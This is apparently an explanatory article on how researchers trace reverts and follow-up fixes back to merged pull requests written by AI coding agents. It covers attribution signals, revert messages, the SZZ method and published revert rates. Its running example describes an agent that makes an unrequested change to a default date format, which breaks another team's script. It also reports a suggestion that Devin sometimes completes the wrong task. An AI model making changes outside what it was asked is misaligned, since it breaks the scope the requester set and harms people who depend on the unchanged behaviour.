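# Reverts and follow-up fixes after AI agents' code changes are merged

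## What can happen to a code change after it is merged?

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a task written in ordinary language, edits a software project's files and submits the result for people to accept or reject. Examples include OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Whether a person or an agent wrote the accepted changes, developers undo some within days, repair others, and rewrite many more over the years because the software grows. These later events are among the few public signs of how good the accepted work was, but they are easy to misread without some idea of how projects keep their records.

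Most projects keep their code in a repository, which holds the files and a record of their earlier versions. Git is the usual program for keeping that record, and GitHub is a website that hosts repositories. Each entry in the record is a commit, a saved set of edits with an author, a date and a short message about its purpose. Developers collect commits on a branch, a line of work kept separate from the others. Each repository has one default branch, according to GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests*, and it normally holds the main code.

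A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a project can review and then accept or refuse. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual order of events, in which a developer makes a branch, commits edits to it, opens the pull request, revises it in discussion with others, and merges it. Reviewers work from a diff, which shows the lines that would be added and deleted, while automated checks such as tests run against the same code. Merging adds the changes to the project's main code. Some projects require an approving review before a merge, while others let developers merge their own pull requests without anyone else reading them.

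### An example: pull request 412

Suppose a company asks an agent to add a JSON option to the export command of its sales software. (JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data.) The agent's pull request, number 412, adds the option, and a developer merges it. The new code mishandles quotation marks, so exporting a customer note that contains a quoted phrase produces a file that other programs cannot read. Number 412 also changes the default date format, which nobody had requested. On day 2, a separate pull request fixes the quotation mark bug. On day 6, a developer reverts number 412 with the message "breaks nightly report", because an overnight script reads the exported dates and fails on the new format. On day 7, the team merges the JSON option again, without the date change.

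The pull request of day 2 is a follow-up fix, a change that repairs a problem introduced by an earlier merged change. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Who Finishes the Job?*, but they require the repair to be a separate pull request. If unreadable files had already been reaching customers, the team might have released the repair as a hotfix, an urgent follow-up fix to software already in use that is released outside the normal schedule.

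On day 6, someone makes a revert, a commit that undoes all or part of an earlier change. Git's revert command records a new commit with the opposite edits and leaves the original in the history, so researchers can still count reverts years later. On GitHub, a developer with the right permissions can press a button on the merged pull request to create a new pull request that reverses it, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes. Someone then has to merge the new pull request. A revert can also conflict with later edits. The day-2 repair edited lines that number 412 had added, so whoever reverts number 412 must also remove the repair.

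A developer who knew that the dates were to blame could have made a partial revert, restoring the old date format and leaving the JSON option alone. Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2021) define reverts strictly in *Quick remedy commits and their impact on mining software repositories*. A complete revert deletes exactly the lines that the preceding commit added and restores exactly the lines it deleted, while a partial revert does so for only some of those lines. In 100 long-lived Java projects, they found 5,083 complete reverts and 958 partial ones. The number of partial reverts is low partly because they compared only neighbouring commits and did not count a commit that removed half of a change and added a new line in its place.

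Day 7 is a relanding, the merge of a corrected version after a revert. Atlassian's *How Revert Pull Request works* describes two ways to do this: reverting the revert, or copying the original commits onto a new branch so that they count as new changes. The history contains one revert whether a feature comes back a day later or never returns, although the first outcome counts much less against the agent.

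The broadest of these measures is churn, the amount of recently written code that developers change or delete within a set time. Studies define it differently. GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools, counted the share of lines that developers reverted or updated less than two weeks after writing them, in code from 2020 to 2023. By that definition, everything that happened to number 412 is churn, but so is a colleague's improvement to a function that was already good. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) discusses GitClear's figure and treats the modification of a line as neutral, because developers also edit code to add features or to keep up with changes elsewhere.

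Whether a team reverts or repairs a change seems to depend mostly on how well it understands the fault and how much harm the fault is doing in the meantime. Finding the exact cause is slow. *Why are Commits being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) describes reverting as a popular though coarse way to recover from a bad change, and one of the messages collected for the study includes a request for "more time to investigate". Wen and colleagues also found that developers reverted first and looked for the cause afterwards. The drawback is that a revert removes good code along with the bad. A team is more likely to repair a garbled quotation mark, which has an obvious cause and a small fix, and to revert a change when a report has failed overnight for unknown reasons.

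### Doing too much and doing it wrong

Number 412 had two faults, which reflect differently on the agent. The mishandled quotation marks are a missing or broken part, meaning something the request called for that the change left out or got wrong. The new date format is an unrequested addition, meaning behaviour or code that the request neither asked for nor needed. Edits that the requested option depends on do not count as unrequested additions, even if nobody asked for them. For example, the agent may have had to bring in a library or split an existing function in two to write JSON at all.

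An agent that garbles quotation marks has attempted the task but lacked the skill to do it correctly, while an agent that changes the date format has gone outside the task, possibly with code that works exactly as intended. Judging whether agents follow instructions requires distinguishing these two problems, because better programming skill would fix the garbling but might not prevent the date change. A good test of the JSON option would have caught the garbled quotation marks before the merge, but it would not normally check the dates in ordinary exports.

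The project's history makes it hard to tell the faults apart. "Breaks nightly report" describes only a symptom. Someone who reads the history a year later and sees a repair to the JSON code on day 2 and a revert on day 6 could easily conclude that the JSON code had failed twice.

### Reverts and repairs before coding agents

People reverted and patched one another's code long before AI agents arrived, so a rate for agents means little without a human rate to compare it with. Shimagaki and colleagues studied two smartphone projects inside Sony Mobile, two releases of Android, the code-review tool Gerrit, and git-repo, a small tool for managing many repositories. They found that 1% to 5% of commits were reverted.

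| System | Commits later reverted | Median days until the revert | Reverts with an identifiable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Mobile X | 3% | 35 | 406 of 513 |
| Sony Mobile Y | 5% | 24 | 414 of 544 |
| Android Lollipop | 1% | 1 | 266 of 970 |
| Android Marshmallow | 2% | 2 | 338 of 1,038 |
| Gerrit | 0.6% | 8 | 42 of 42 |
| git-repo | 1% | 12 | 7 of 7 |

The researchers sorted the reverts into 13 common reasons, six internal to the team (such as a compilation error, a new bug or a wrong approach) and seven external (such as a dropped requirement, a supplier's update or a complaint from users). At Sony Mobile, external reasons made up 80% and 86% of the reverts that the researchers could classify. Developers there often wrote a temporary patch around a bug in a supplier's code, then reverted it as planned when the official fix arrived. In the two Android releases, more than 70% of the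 classified reverts had internal causes. A revert rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of project, regardless of the skill of whoever wrote the code.

The time before a revert also varies with the reason for it. Sony's developers reverted commits that introduced bugs after a median of 6 days in one project and 4 in the other, but they reverted commits for features the company no longer wanted after 41 and 50 days. A study that tracks changes for only a month will miss many of these slower reverts.

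None of the 13 reasons quite matches the unrequested addition. "Incomplete fix" comes close to describing a missing part. "Introducing bugs" covers side effects and would probably include the date change in number 412, alongside ordinary coding errors. "Unnecessary feature" sounds the closest, but Shimagaki and colleagues reserved it for work that was valid at first and became superfluous when requirements changed, which nearly implies that somebody had asked for the feature. The bigger obstacle is that they could assign a reason to only 47% of reverts, mainly because Android developers so often gave no explanation in the message.

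Wen and colleagues studied the quick repairs that developers make to their own commits. From 1,497 Java projects selected in November 2018, they took commits that came within five minutes of the same developer's previous commit and mentioned it in the message. They inspected 500 by hand and found that 458 were repairs. The largest group, 165, added something the developer had left out, such as a forgotten file or the rest of an unfinished feature. In one project, the commit message listed three new sub-features but the code contained only two. Of the rest, 79 fixed bugs, 68 fixed build problems, 58 were reverts, 49 concerned documentation and 39 tidied the code.

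So the most common mistake among these human programmers was leaving something out, though they also included code they shouldn't have. Some of the cleanup removed leftover debugging code or unused code, and some of the reverts removed edits the developer had not meant to include. The proportions hold only for mistakes that people notice and admit at once. The sample could not include, for example, a date format that breaks another team's report six days later.

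Their cases also show that a revert doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed to solve the problem. A developer on Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, reverted a bug fix because the commit message lacked the bug's tracking number. On Tomcat, a web server, a fix solved the reported problem, but a developer reverted it because it had caused others.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of the public evidence on agents comes from AIDev, a dataset of agent-written pull requests on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes the first version, which has 456,535 pull requests and ends on June 22, 2025. The current version, from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), ends less than six weeks later and has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

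The three researchers built the first version by searching GitHub for a different signal for each agent. Rahman and colleagues give the current totals per agent, and *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for a smaller curated subset.

| Agent | Signal in the pull request | Search starts | Whole dataset | Curated subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
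| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with "codex/" | May 16, 2025 | 814,522 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with "copilot/", and Copilot's own account | January 1, 2025 | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with "cursor/" | January 1, 2025 | 32,941 | 1,541 |
| Devin | Devin's own account | December 24, 2024 | 29,744 | 4,827 |
| Claude Code | Credit line naming Claude as co-author | February 24, 2025 | 5,137 | 459 |

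Studies that use AIDev count a change as agent-written if it carries one of these signals, and this attribution can be wrong. Codex accounts for 87% of the whole dataset and 65% of the curated subset, so a simple average across agents mostly reflects Codex. The products also worked differently from one another in 2025. Rahman and colleagues describe Devin as an autonomous engineer that takes tasks from a team, while with the other four, a developer typically started each task and reviewed the result.

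The curated subset covers repositories with more than 100 stars (marks of approval from GitHub users, and a rough measure of popularity). It contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories, with their reviews, comments and commits. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) dates the pull requests from December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025. The name "AIDev-pop" has been used for different subsets. Li and colleagues coined it in 2025 for repositories with at least 500 stars, which had 7,122 pull requests at the time, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues use the same threshold. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) uses the name for the 100-star subset. The dataset also labels each pull request by purpose, but only 16 in the curated subset are labeled "revert", and those are cases where an agent undid something. To find out which agent-written changes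 other people undid, researchers have to search each project's later history.

For comparison, AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests by people, from 818 repositories, created between January and June 2025. Li and colleagues drew them from the 500-star repositories, so the human sample leaves out the less popular projects in the curated subset. It also ends a month before the agent sample, which matters for Codex because that agent only appeared in mid-May. The dataset doesn't include commits or reviews for the human pull requests, so each research team has to fetch them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of the human pull requests, about one in six, after finding that bots or agents had made them. Studies that leave them in will tend to understate any difference between agents and people.

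Duma and colleagues' results are a good argument for comparing agent and human changes within the same repository, so that differences between projects do not drive the result. Across the curated subset, 61.4% of agent pull requests received no review, but in the repositories that also appear in the human sample, the figure was 28.9% for agents and 34.5% for people. However, many reviews of agent pull requests came from other AI tools, and well over half of the reviewed agent pull requests had no human reviewer.

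Yoshioka and colleagues found that the same account submitted and merged the pull request in 77.5% of merged agent cases, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the account of the developer who launched them, so in many of these cases the developer, rather than the agent, probably merged the change, as happened with number 412.

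## How is a revert or fix traced back to a change an agent wrote?

Before counting a revert or follow-up fix against an agent, researchers have to establish that an agent wrote the original change and that the later change undid or repaired it. A project's history rarely records either fact explicitly, so researchers infer the author from traces the agent's software leaves behind, and they infer the link between the two changes from commit messages, branch names, and the files or lines that both touched.

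### From a change to its author

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports the widest search for agents' traces. The search used December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub and other hosts.

Some agents commit from a bot account, so searching for the account's email address finds their commits. Others leave a signature in the commit message, such as Claude Code's co-author line. Aider, an open-source tool, adds "(aider)" to the end of the developer's name on the commit. Khosravani and Mockus also looked for configuration files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which hold a project's settings or instructions for an agent.

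They checked samples of each trace by hand. In the April 2026 snapshot, all 92 bot-account commits were correct, as were 90.5% of the message signatures and 86.8% of the author-name suffixes. Of the configuration files, 92% really belonged to the agent, but such a file shows only that a project has set up an agent, not which changes the agent wrote. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit with Claude's account or signature.

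Searching by bot account is reliable but finds few commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching by Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 found using accounts and message signatures together. By April 2026 the share was still only 4.0%. Even the combined count is a minimum, because nobody knows how many Claude Code commits carry no trace.

Searching text finds far more, but the results depend on the exact pattern. Khosravani and Mockus's original pattern for Replit, a service that builds apps from descriptions, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, and only one was correct. Their corrected pattern matched 312,705. Loose patterns also matched people's commits by mistake. A search for "codex" picked up commits that only mentioned something of that name, and a search for authors called Claude picked up people with that name.

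A correct signature doesn't show how much of the change the agent wrote. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, including 21.8% where the work was mixed, and 6.2% were people's work. From a sample of 200 pull requests on the human side of the dataset, the paper estimated that 5.5% showed signs of an AI tool having written the code or the description (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%). Another 21% came from automation bots, such as programs that update a project's libraries. Checks of this kind can't detect AI that a developer used privately without leaving a trace.

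Branch names help identify some agent-written changes that carry no marker, especially those from Codex. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of Codex commits carried any marker, so they left Codex out when they measured who had written individual commits. Codex pull requests are much easier to recognise than its commits because of their branch names.

The same problem exists in companies' private code. *Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) studied pull requests reviewed by Greptile, a company that sells automated code review and that Gupta co-founded. Fewer than 1% had a bot as their author, but in March 2026 nearly 20% had a footer naming a co-author such as Claude or Devin, and 32,000 came from branches with names starting with "codex/". Gupta assigned each pull request to one agent, although Claude Code may have reviewed and revised a change that Codex started.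 Gupta also suspects that much of the "human" code came from people using AI in their editors.

### Pull requests and commits reveal different agents

AIDev finds agents through pull requests, while Khosravani and Mockus mostly found them through commits. When they compared the two sets of agents, they found almost no overlap.

| Agent | Repositories found through pull requests (AIDev, to July 2025) | Repositories found through commits (October 2025 snapshot) |
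|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 84,704 | 201 |
| GitHub Copilot | 14,492 | 85,739 |
| Cursor | 12,699 | 0 |
| Devin | 4,747 | 7,050 |
| Claude Code | 1,915 | 17,295 |

The difference in periods explains only part of the gap. Within AIDev's period, the commit search found 7,102 repositories using Claude Code, 79% of which were missing from AIDev. The commit search found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories. Devin was the only agent that appeared in large numbers in both sources, with 3,657 repositories in common.

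Searching for Devin's pull requests also finds a different mix of work than searching for its direct commits. Of its pull requests with a recognisable type, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% of its direct commits. A revert rate based on pull requests would therefore cover a different mix of tasks than one based on commits, even for the same agent.

Khosravani and Mockus attribute the near-absence of Codex and Cursor from commits to squash merging, which collapses a pull request's commits into one. For Codex, a better explanation seems to be that its commits already carry the developer's name before anyone squashes them. GitHub lists losing track of who authored the original commits as a disadvantage of squashing, but less of that information is lost than before. Until late 2019, whoever opened the pull request became the sole author of the squashed commit. According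 to GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019), the site now credits every commit author in the pull request as a co-author. If an agent commits from its own account, its name should therefore remain in the list of co-authors, although a search of the author field alone would miss it.

Squashing also creates a commit with a new identifier, and the originals never enter the main branch. Anyone who starts from a pull request must first work out which commit it became, or a later revert of that commit will appear unrelated to the agent. Rahman and colleagues did this for 2,794 merged pull requests. Developers had squashed or rebased 2,575 of them (rebasing copies the commits one by one onto the main branch, again with new identifiers). For 2,488, they took a commit made within 180 seconds of the recorded merge, choosing by commit message if there were several. For 187, no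 commit was that close, so they took the only one within three days whose message named the pull request.

### Reverts that name what they undo

Once the original change has been identified, a standard revert is the easiest kind of follow-up to trace back to it. Git's revert command writes a title consisting of the word "Revert" and the original title, followed by a message that starts "This reverts commit" and gives the full identifier. A script can use that identifier to link the two changes with near certainty. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a study of the Linux kernel, counted only reverts that identified a commit in this way, because finding the others requires guesswork.

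The resulting count is a minimum, because some reverts don't carry Git's standard message. Developers can rewrite the message, which Git opens for editing by default when they run the *revert* command from a terminal. They can also have Git apply the opposite edits without making a commit, which is convenient for undoing several changes at once, and then write any message they like. Or they can delete the offending code by hand. A search for full identifiers may miss even a careful developer's revert, because an option in the *revert* command replaces the usual sentence with a shortened identifier, the original title and the date. This leaves the new commit's title free for the reason behind the revert.

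Partial reverts are harder to trace because developers tend to describe them in their own words. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) gives an example in which one commit reverted the addition of a method to a class called FilterProcessor. The next commit undid part of that revert because the revert had affected too much other code. Its message began "Reverted the part of the previous commit" and included no identifier to search for. Anyone counting the word "revert" would count both commits as reverts of the original change, although the second restored some of it.

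A complete revert of a revert causes a similar problem. Git now starts its title with "Reapply", but the message body still includes a sentence identifying it as a revert of the earlier revert commit. A script that counts these sentences will record two failures even though the feature is back in the product. To avoid this, researchers have to follow the chain of reverts to its end and check whether the original code returned.

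A revert made with GitHub's revert button can also be traced through its branch name. According to Gupta, GitHub automatically forms this name from "revert-", the number of the original pull request and the name of its branch. If Codex had written pull request 412, for example, the revert branch might be called "revert-412-codex/json-export", which identifies both the pull request and the agent without the need to read a commit message.

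This rule misses every revert that developers make without the button. According to GitHub, they may need to revert individual commits instead if later edits conflict with the revert, or if the original pull request was not merged on GitHub. Conflicts are more likely in files that change often, so the rule probably misses more reverts there. The branch is also created as soon as someone presses the button, so its name doesn't show whether the team merged the revert. If someone later uses the button to undo the revert, the new branch name contains the revert's pull request number, and a script that doesn't check for this would attribute the failure to whoever made the revert.

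A looser approach is to search the messages of all later commits to the same files for "revert". This finds manual and partial reverts if the developer used the word. It misses reverts described as "undo", "back out" or "roll back", and those that nobody described. It also includes reverts of other people's changes to the same files, and messages such as "revert to English when no language is set", which describe what the program does. Comparing the code itself, as Wen and colleagues did with neighbouring commits, doesn't depend on how the message is worded.

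### A later fix to the same file

Follow-up fixes have no standard message, so researchers look for overlap. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treated a later pull request as a candidate fix if it met four conditions:

1. It merged in the same repository within 30 days of the original.
2. AIDev labelled its purpose as a fix.
3. It changed at least one of the files that the original had changed.
4. At least one shared file was something other than boilerplate, such as a changelog or an automatically generated file, since nearly every pull request changes those.

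The researchers point out that this rule misses repairs made in a different file, after more than 30 days, inside a pull request with another purpose, or by direct commit without a pull request. It also picks up unrelated fixes in files that are fixed often, so a study that doesn't check each candidate mostly measures how often the files are fixed. The researchers therefore checked every candidate, and only about one in five of the agent changes with a candidate fix still had one afterwards.

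Khosravani and Mockus used an even simpler rule for bug fixes by people, attributing each bug to whichever commit had last touched the same file. They tested it on 357 pairs of fixes and files against SZZ, a method that works line by line. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change, but this is weak evidence for the simple rule because agents were rarely involved. The simple rule traced 2.0% of cases to an agent and SZZ traced 1.1%, or about seven cases against four, so a rule that always picked a person would have agreed with SZZ just as often. The archive was also missing between 15% and 46% of the later commits, so the last recorded commit to a file was often not the actual last one.

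### Tracing the broken lines with SZZ

SZZ is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It relies on the idea that a bad change adds lines which a fix later removes. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe its steps:

1. Find commits that fix bugs, by matching commit messages with reports in the project's bug tracker.
2. For each line that a fix deletes or changes, find the commit that last changed it. Git's blame command does this by listing the latest commit for every line in a file.
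3. Discard commits that could not have caused the bug, such as those made after somebody reported it.

In the export example, the repair on day 2 changes a line that writes text into the JSON file. Git's blame command shows that the line came from number 412's commit, and the branch name or account then identifies the agent.

SZZ can misidentify bug fixes before it starts tracing them. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding by Herbold and colleagues that half of the changes SZZ identified as bug fixes did not fix bugs, because people often file requests for improvements as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

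To test the tracing step, researchers need bugs with a known cause. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) collected fixes whose developers had named the commit that introduced the bug, and filtered them by hand. Linux kernel developers have recorded the same information since October 2013 in a line starting with "Fixes:", and Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes from these lines. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) and *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested the basic version of SZZ again. In the table, precision is the share of commits identified by SZZ that caused the bug, and recall is the share of the actual causes that SZZ found.

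| Test | Fixes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, six versions of SZZ (Lyu and colleagues) | 76,046 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.40–0.60 |
| Linux kernel, September 2025 to January 2026 (Risse and Böhme) | 100 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Apache projects (Risse and Böhme) | 243 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Java projects (Risse and Böhme) | 75 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Java projects (Kondo and colleagues) | 79 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

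SZZ finds roughly 60% of the causes, and about half of the commits it flags are wrong. The two Java tests draw on the same collection by Rosa and colleagues, but their precision differs widely. This is probably because Risse and Böhme calculated precision for each fix and averaged the results, while Kondo and colleagues pooled all 186 commits that SZZ flagged. A few fixes that touch many old lines can cause SZZ to flag dozens of wrong commits, which lowers the pooled figure much more than the average.

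SZZ misses some causes because no line in the fix can be traced back to them. In the Linux data, more than 17% of fixes only added lines. One repaired a kernel function by inserting a two-line check. In over 13% of the kernel cases, the cause and the fix had no file in common. For example, a developer changed a constant that several files shared, but forgot to update the unit conversion in one of them. The later fix changed only that file.

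Sometimes the commit that introduced the bug did change the right line, but a later commit edited that line again. Lyu and colleagues traced the full history of each line in 17,552 cases where SZZ had failed for reasons other than missing lines, and found the bug-introducing commit in 17.7% of them. However, searching the full history makes every commit that changed the line a candidate.

Moved and tidied code is a source of false accusations. If a person moves an agent's function to another file, a simple blame search may name that person for a bug the agent wrote. If an agent reorganises old code, it may in turn take the blame for a bug that a person wrote years ago. Rahman and colleagues collected several published error rates for this part of the process:

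- Blaming whole lines identified the correct commit for 75% to 91% of code fragments, compared with 94.5% to 99.2% for a method that follows individual words and symbols.
- Changing the algorithm that Git uses to compare two versions of a file altered SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.
- Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, accounted for 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flagged as introducing bugs.
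- Up to 15% of bug fixes also contained unrelated changes, whose lines SZZ traces as if they were part of the bug.

Later versions of SZZ are designed to skip formatting, moved code and similar edits, but they have brought little improvement. In Kondo and colleagues' test, the version that ignores refactoring had a precision of only 0.25. Keeping only the most recent suspected change raised precision to 0.54, but recall fell to 0.47.

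AI agents are much better than basic SZZ at tracing a fix to the commit that introduced the bug. On the 100 recent kernel fixes, Risse and Böhme's agent reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for basic SZZ (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1). Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code the repository and the fix and asked which commit had introduced the bug. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.39 for basic SZZ. It usually read the list of commits and then examined the likely ones. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`.

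Kondo and colleagues then looked at the 22 cases where Claude Code had disagreed with the recorded cause at least once in three runs. Claude Code was wrong in six and the record was wrong in seven. The other nine had no single clear answer. In four of those, an old commit contained a bug that did no harm until a later commit changed how the code was used, and it's debatable which of the two "introduced" the bug.

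Number 412 would have become such a case if the team had kept the new date format and changed the overnight script to accept it. The fix would have been in a file that number 412 never changed, so a search for fixes to the same file would have missed it. SZZ would have traced the fix to whoever wrote the script's date-reading code, possibly years earlier.

SZZ's errors matter even more when comparing the two faults in number 412, omissions and unrequested additions. Developers often repair an omission by adding lines, which SZZ cannot trace, and remove an unrequested addition by deleting lines, which it traces well. A study that relies on SZZ could therefore overstate how common unrequested additions are relative to omissions. None of the tests above compared SZZ's errors on agent-written code with its errors on human code, so the two may differ.

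### Pull request 412 under each rule

The table applies each rule to the export example. The day-2 repair and the day-6 revert should count against number 412, but the day-7 relanding should not, because it only restores the feature.

| Rule | Day 2: repair | Day 6: revert | Day 7: relanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit identifier in the message | Missed | Missed, because the developer replaced the standard text | Wrongly counted if the team reverted the revert and kept the standard text |
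| GitHub's revert branch name | Missed | Caught only if the developer used the button | Linked to the revert if the team used the button again |
| "Revert" in later commits to the same file | Missed | Missed, because the message is "breaks nightly report" | Wrongly counted if the message contains the word |
| Later fix to the same file within 30 days | Caught | Caught only if someone labels it a fix | Ignored if labelled as a feature |
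| SZZ | Caught if the team recorded the bug | Caught only if someone treats it as a bug fix | Ignored |

The revert is the most serious of the three events, but no rule is certain to find it. The revert button might not have worked, because the day-2 repair had edited the same lines. Both message searches would have found the revert if the developer had kept Git's standard message and written the reason underneath. If a researcher ran SZZ on the revert, it would identify both number 412 and the day-2 repair as changes that introduced the bug, because the revert also had to remove the lines the repair had corrected.

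## How often are merged agent changes reverted?

Most published figures lie between 1 and 14 reverts per 1,000 merged agent changes, and the range for people's changes is nearly the same. One study reports much higher rates, 61 per 1,000 for Codex and 145 for Devin, mainly because of how it searches for reverts. Because the search method can affect the rate this much, comparisons between agents and people are most useful within the same study.

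### Reverts made with GitHub's button

The largest recent count of pull requests comes from customers of Greptile, which sells code review. Gupta studied the pull requests these customers merged between March 15 and April 14, 2026, and counted a revert only if its branch was named the way GitHub's revert button names branches. Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) repeats the figures and also reports that the human baseline comes from pull requests merged in the same period. Gupta published the results on May 5, so developers had at most three weeks to revert the last of these changes.

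Greptile publishes revert rates but not counts, so the approximate counts below were calculated by multiplying each rate by the number of pull requests. The last column shows how many reverts each agent would have had if its pull requests had been reverted at the human rate.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverts per 1,000 | Approximate reverts | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
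| Codex | 25,948 | 1.19 | 31 | 71 |
| Claude | 198,969 | 1.80 | 358 | 541 |
| People | 674,880 | 2.72 | 1,836 | 1,836 |
| Cursor | 7,335 | 3.41 | 25 | 20 |
| Devin | 11,131 | 3.50 | 39 | 30 |

Codex and Claude are too far below the human revert rate for chance to be a plausible explanation, but chance could plausibly explain the differences for Devin and Cursor. If both had the same real rate as people, Devin would still have 39 or more reverts about 7% of the time, and Cursor would have 25 or more about 15% of the time. The gap between Codex and Claude is also fairly uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 3% of the time. These calculations treat every revert as a separate event, but a team may revert several related pull requests at once, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

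Devin's high revert rate puzzled Gupta, because Greptile's automated reviewer had flagged fewer critical problems per line in Devin's code than in people's. Gupta suggests that Devin sometimes completes the wrong task, which a search for common bugs would miss, but has no way to confirm this. Devin had only about nine more reverts than expected, so its high rate may be due to chance.

Gupta also checked whether developers were giving agents the easy work, by looking at developers who had opened at least three AI-written pull requests and three others in April 2026. Their AI-written pull requests were slightly larger, with a median of 171 changed lines compared with 143 for the others. Both kinds touched a median of four files. The table gives these developers' revert rates by pull request size.

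| Files changed | AI-written, reverts per 1,000 | Other, reverts per 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.36 | 2.99 | 12% higher |
| 2–3 | 3.02 | 2.99 | About equal |
| 4–10 | 2.38 | 2.88 | 17% lower |
| More than 10 | 2.57 | 3.57 | 28% lower |

Gupta had expected agents to do worse on large changes, but they did better. However, the post doesn't include the number of pull requests in each size group. If the groups were equal in size, each rate would be based on only 120 to 190 reverts, and only the gap for the largest changes would clearly be too big to explain by chance.

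The agents' apparent advantage is also smaller in this comparison. In the first table, the four agents together had 1.86 reverts per 1,000 changes, about a third below the human rate. Among developers who used both methods, the simple average across the four change sizes is 2.83 for AI-written changes, about 9% lower than the 3.11 for the rest. The two tables cover slightly different periods, but much of the original gap probably reflects which developers and companies use agents rather than the quality of the code.

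### Edits to the same files within a week

Because reverts are so rare, Gupta also measured churn, the share of pull requests in which a different author edited one of the same files again within seven days. Greptile doesn't store diffs, so Gupta could check only the files that Greptile's reviewer had commented on, which limited the measure to about 40% of merged pull requests. In April 2026, churn averaged 5.7% for Codex, 8.1% for Claude, 8.8% for Cursor's background agent, 10.0% for people and 13.5% for Devin.

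Gupta describes this as the same ranking as for reverts, but Cursor's rate was above the human rate for reverts and is below it here. Devin's figure may be too high. Gupta excluded edits by the original author because those are usually planned continuations. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, so if the developer who assigned the task edits the same file the next day, that edit is probably counted as someone else's. The same edit after a Codex pull request would be excluded, because Codex uses the developer's account.

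This measure is also a poor guide to faults, since it includes colleagues' unrelated work on the same file. It hardly changes with the size of the pull request, even though a larger change gives colleagues more files to edit. For people's pull requests, it stays between 9.8% and 10.5% whether they changed one file or more than ten. This is probably because Gupta could check only the files with comments.

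### Revert messages on the most-edited file

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports much higher rates for public projects. Kraishan used the curated subset of AIDev, with pull requests from December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025, and looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge. The revert rate was 6.1% for 17,756 Codex pull requests, 14.5% for 2,185 Devin pull requests, and 11.5% for pull requests by people. Compared with people, the odds ratio for a revert was 0.50 for Codex (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) and 1.31 for Devin (1.11 to 1.54). The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people.

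However, Kraishan's method doesn't establish that anyone reverted those pull requests. For each one, he method found the file with the most changes, collected the later commits to that file, and flagged those with revert-style messages. The paper doesn't describe checking what the flagged commits undid.

If a colleague added a spreadsheet option to the main file of pull request 412 and later reverted that addition, Kraishan's rule would count the revert against pull request 412. Kraishan acknowledges that searching messages misses rewrites that the messages don't mention, but doesn't discuss reverts of other people's changes.

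The 4,027 pull requests in the human baseline come from only 810 of the 2,807 repositories in the comparison. Kraishan calls the baseline matched because agents also worked in those 810 repositories, but they contain only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests must therefore come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. AIDev's human sample also leaves out the less popular projects, and Kraishan doesn't describe removing the bots and agents that Duma and colleagues found in it.

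Kraishan measures churn as the number of later commits to the most-edited file within 90 days, per 100 lines changed in the original pull request. The median is 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so both figures correspond to roughly two or three later commits. Before adjusting for size, Kraishan found only a negligible difference between the two groups. Copilot's files had the fewest later commits of any group, while Codex's had slightly more than people's.

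### Reverts of individual commits

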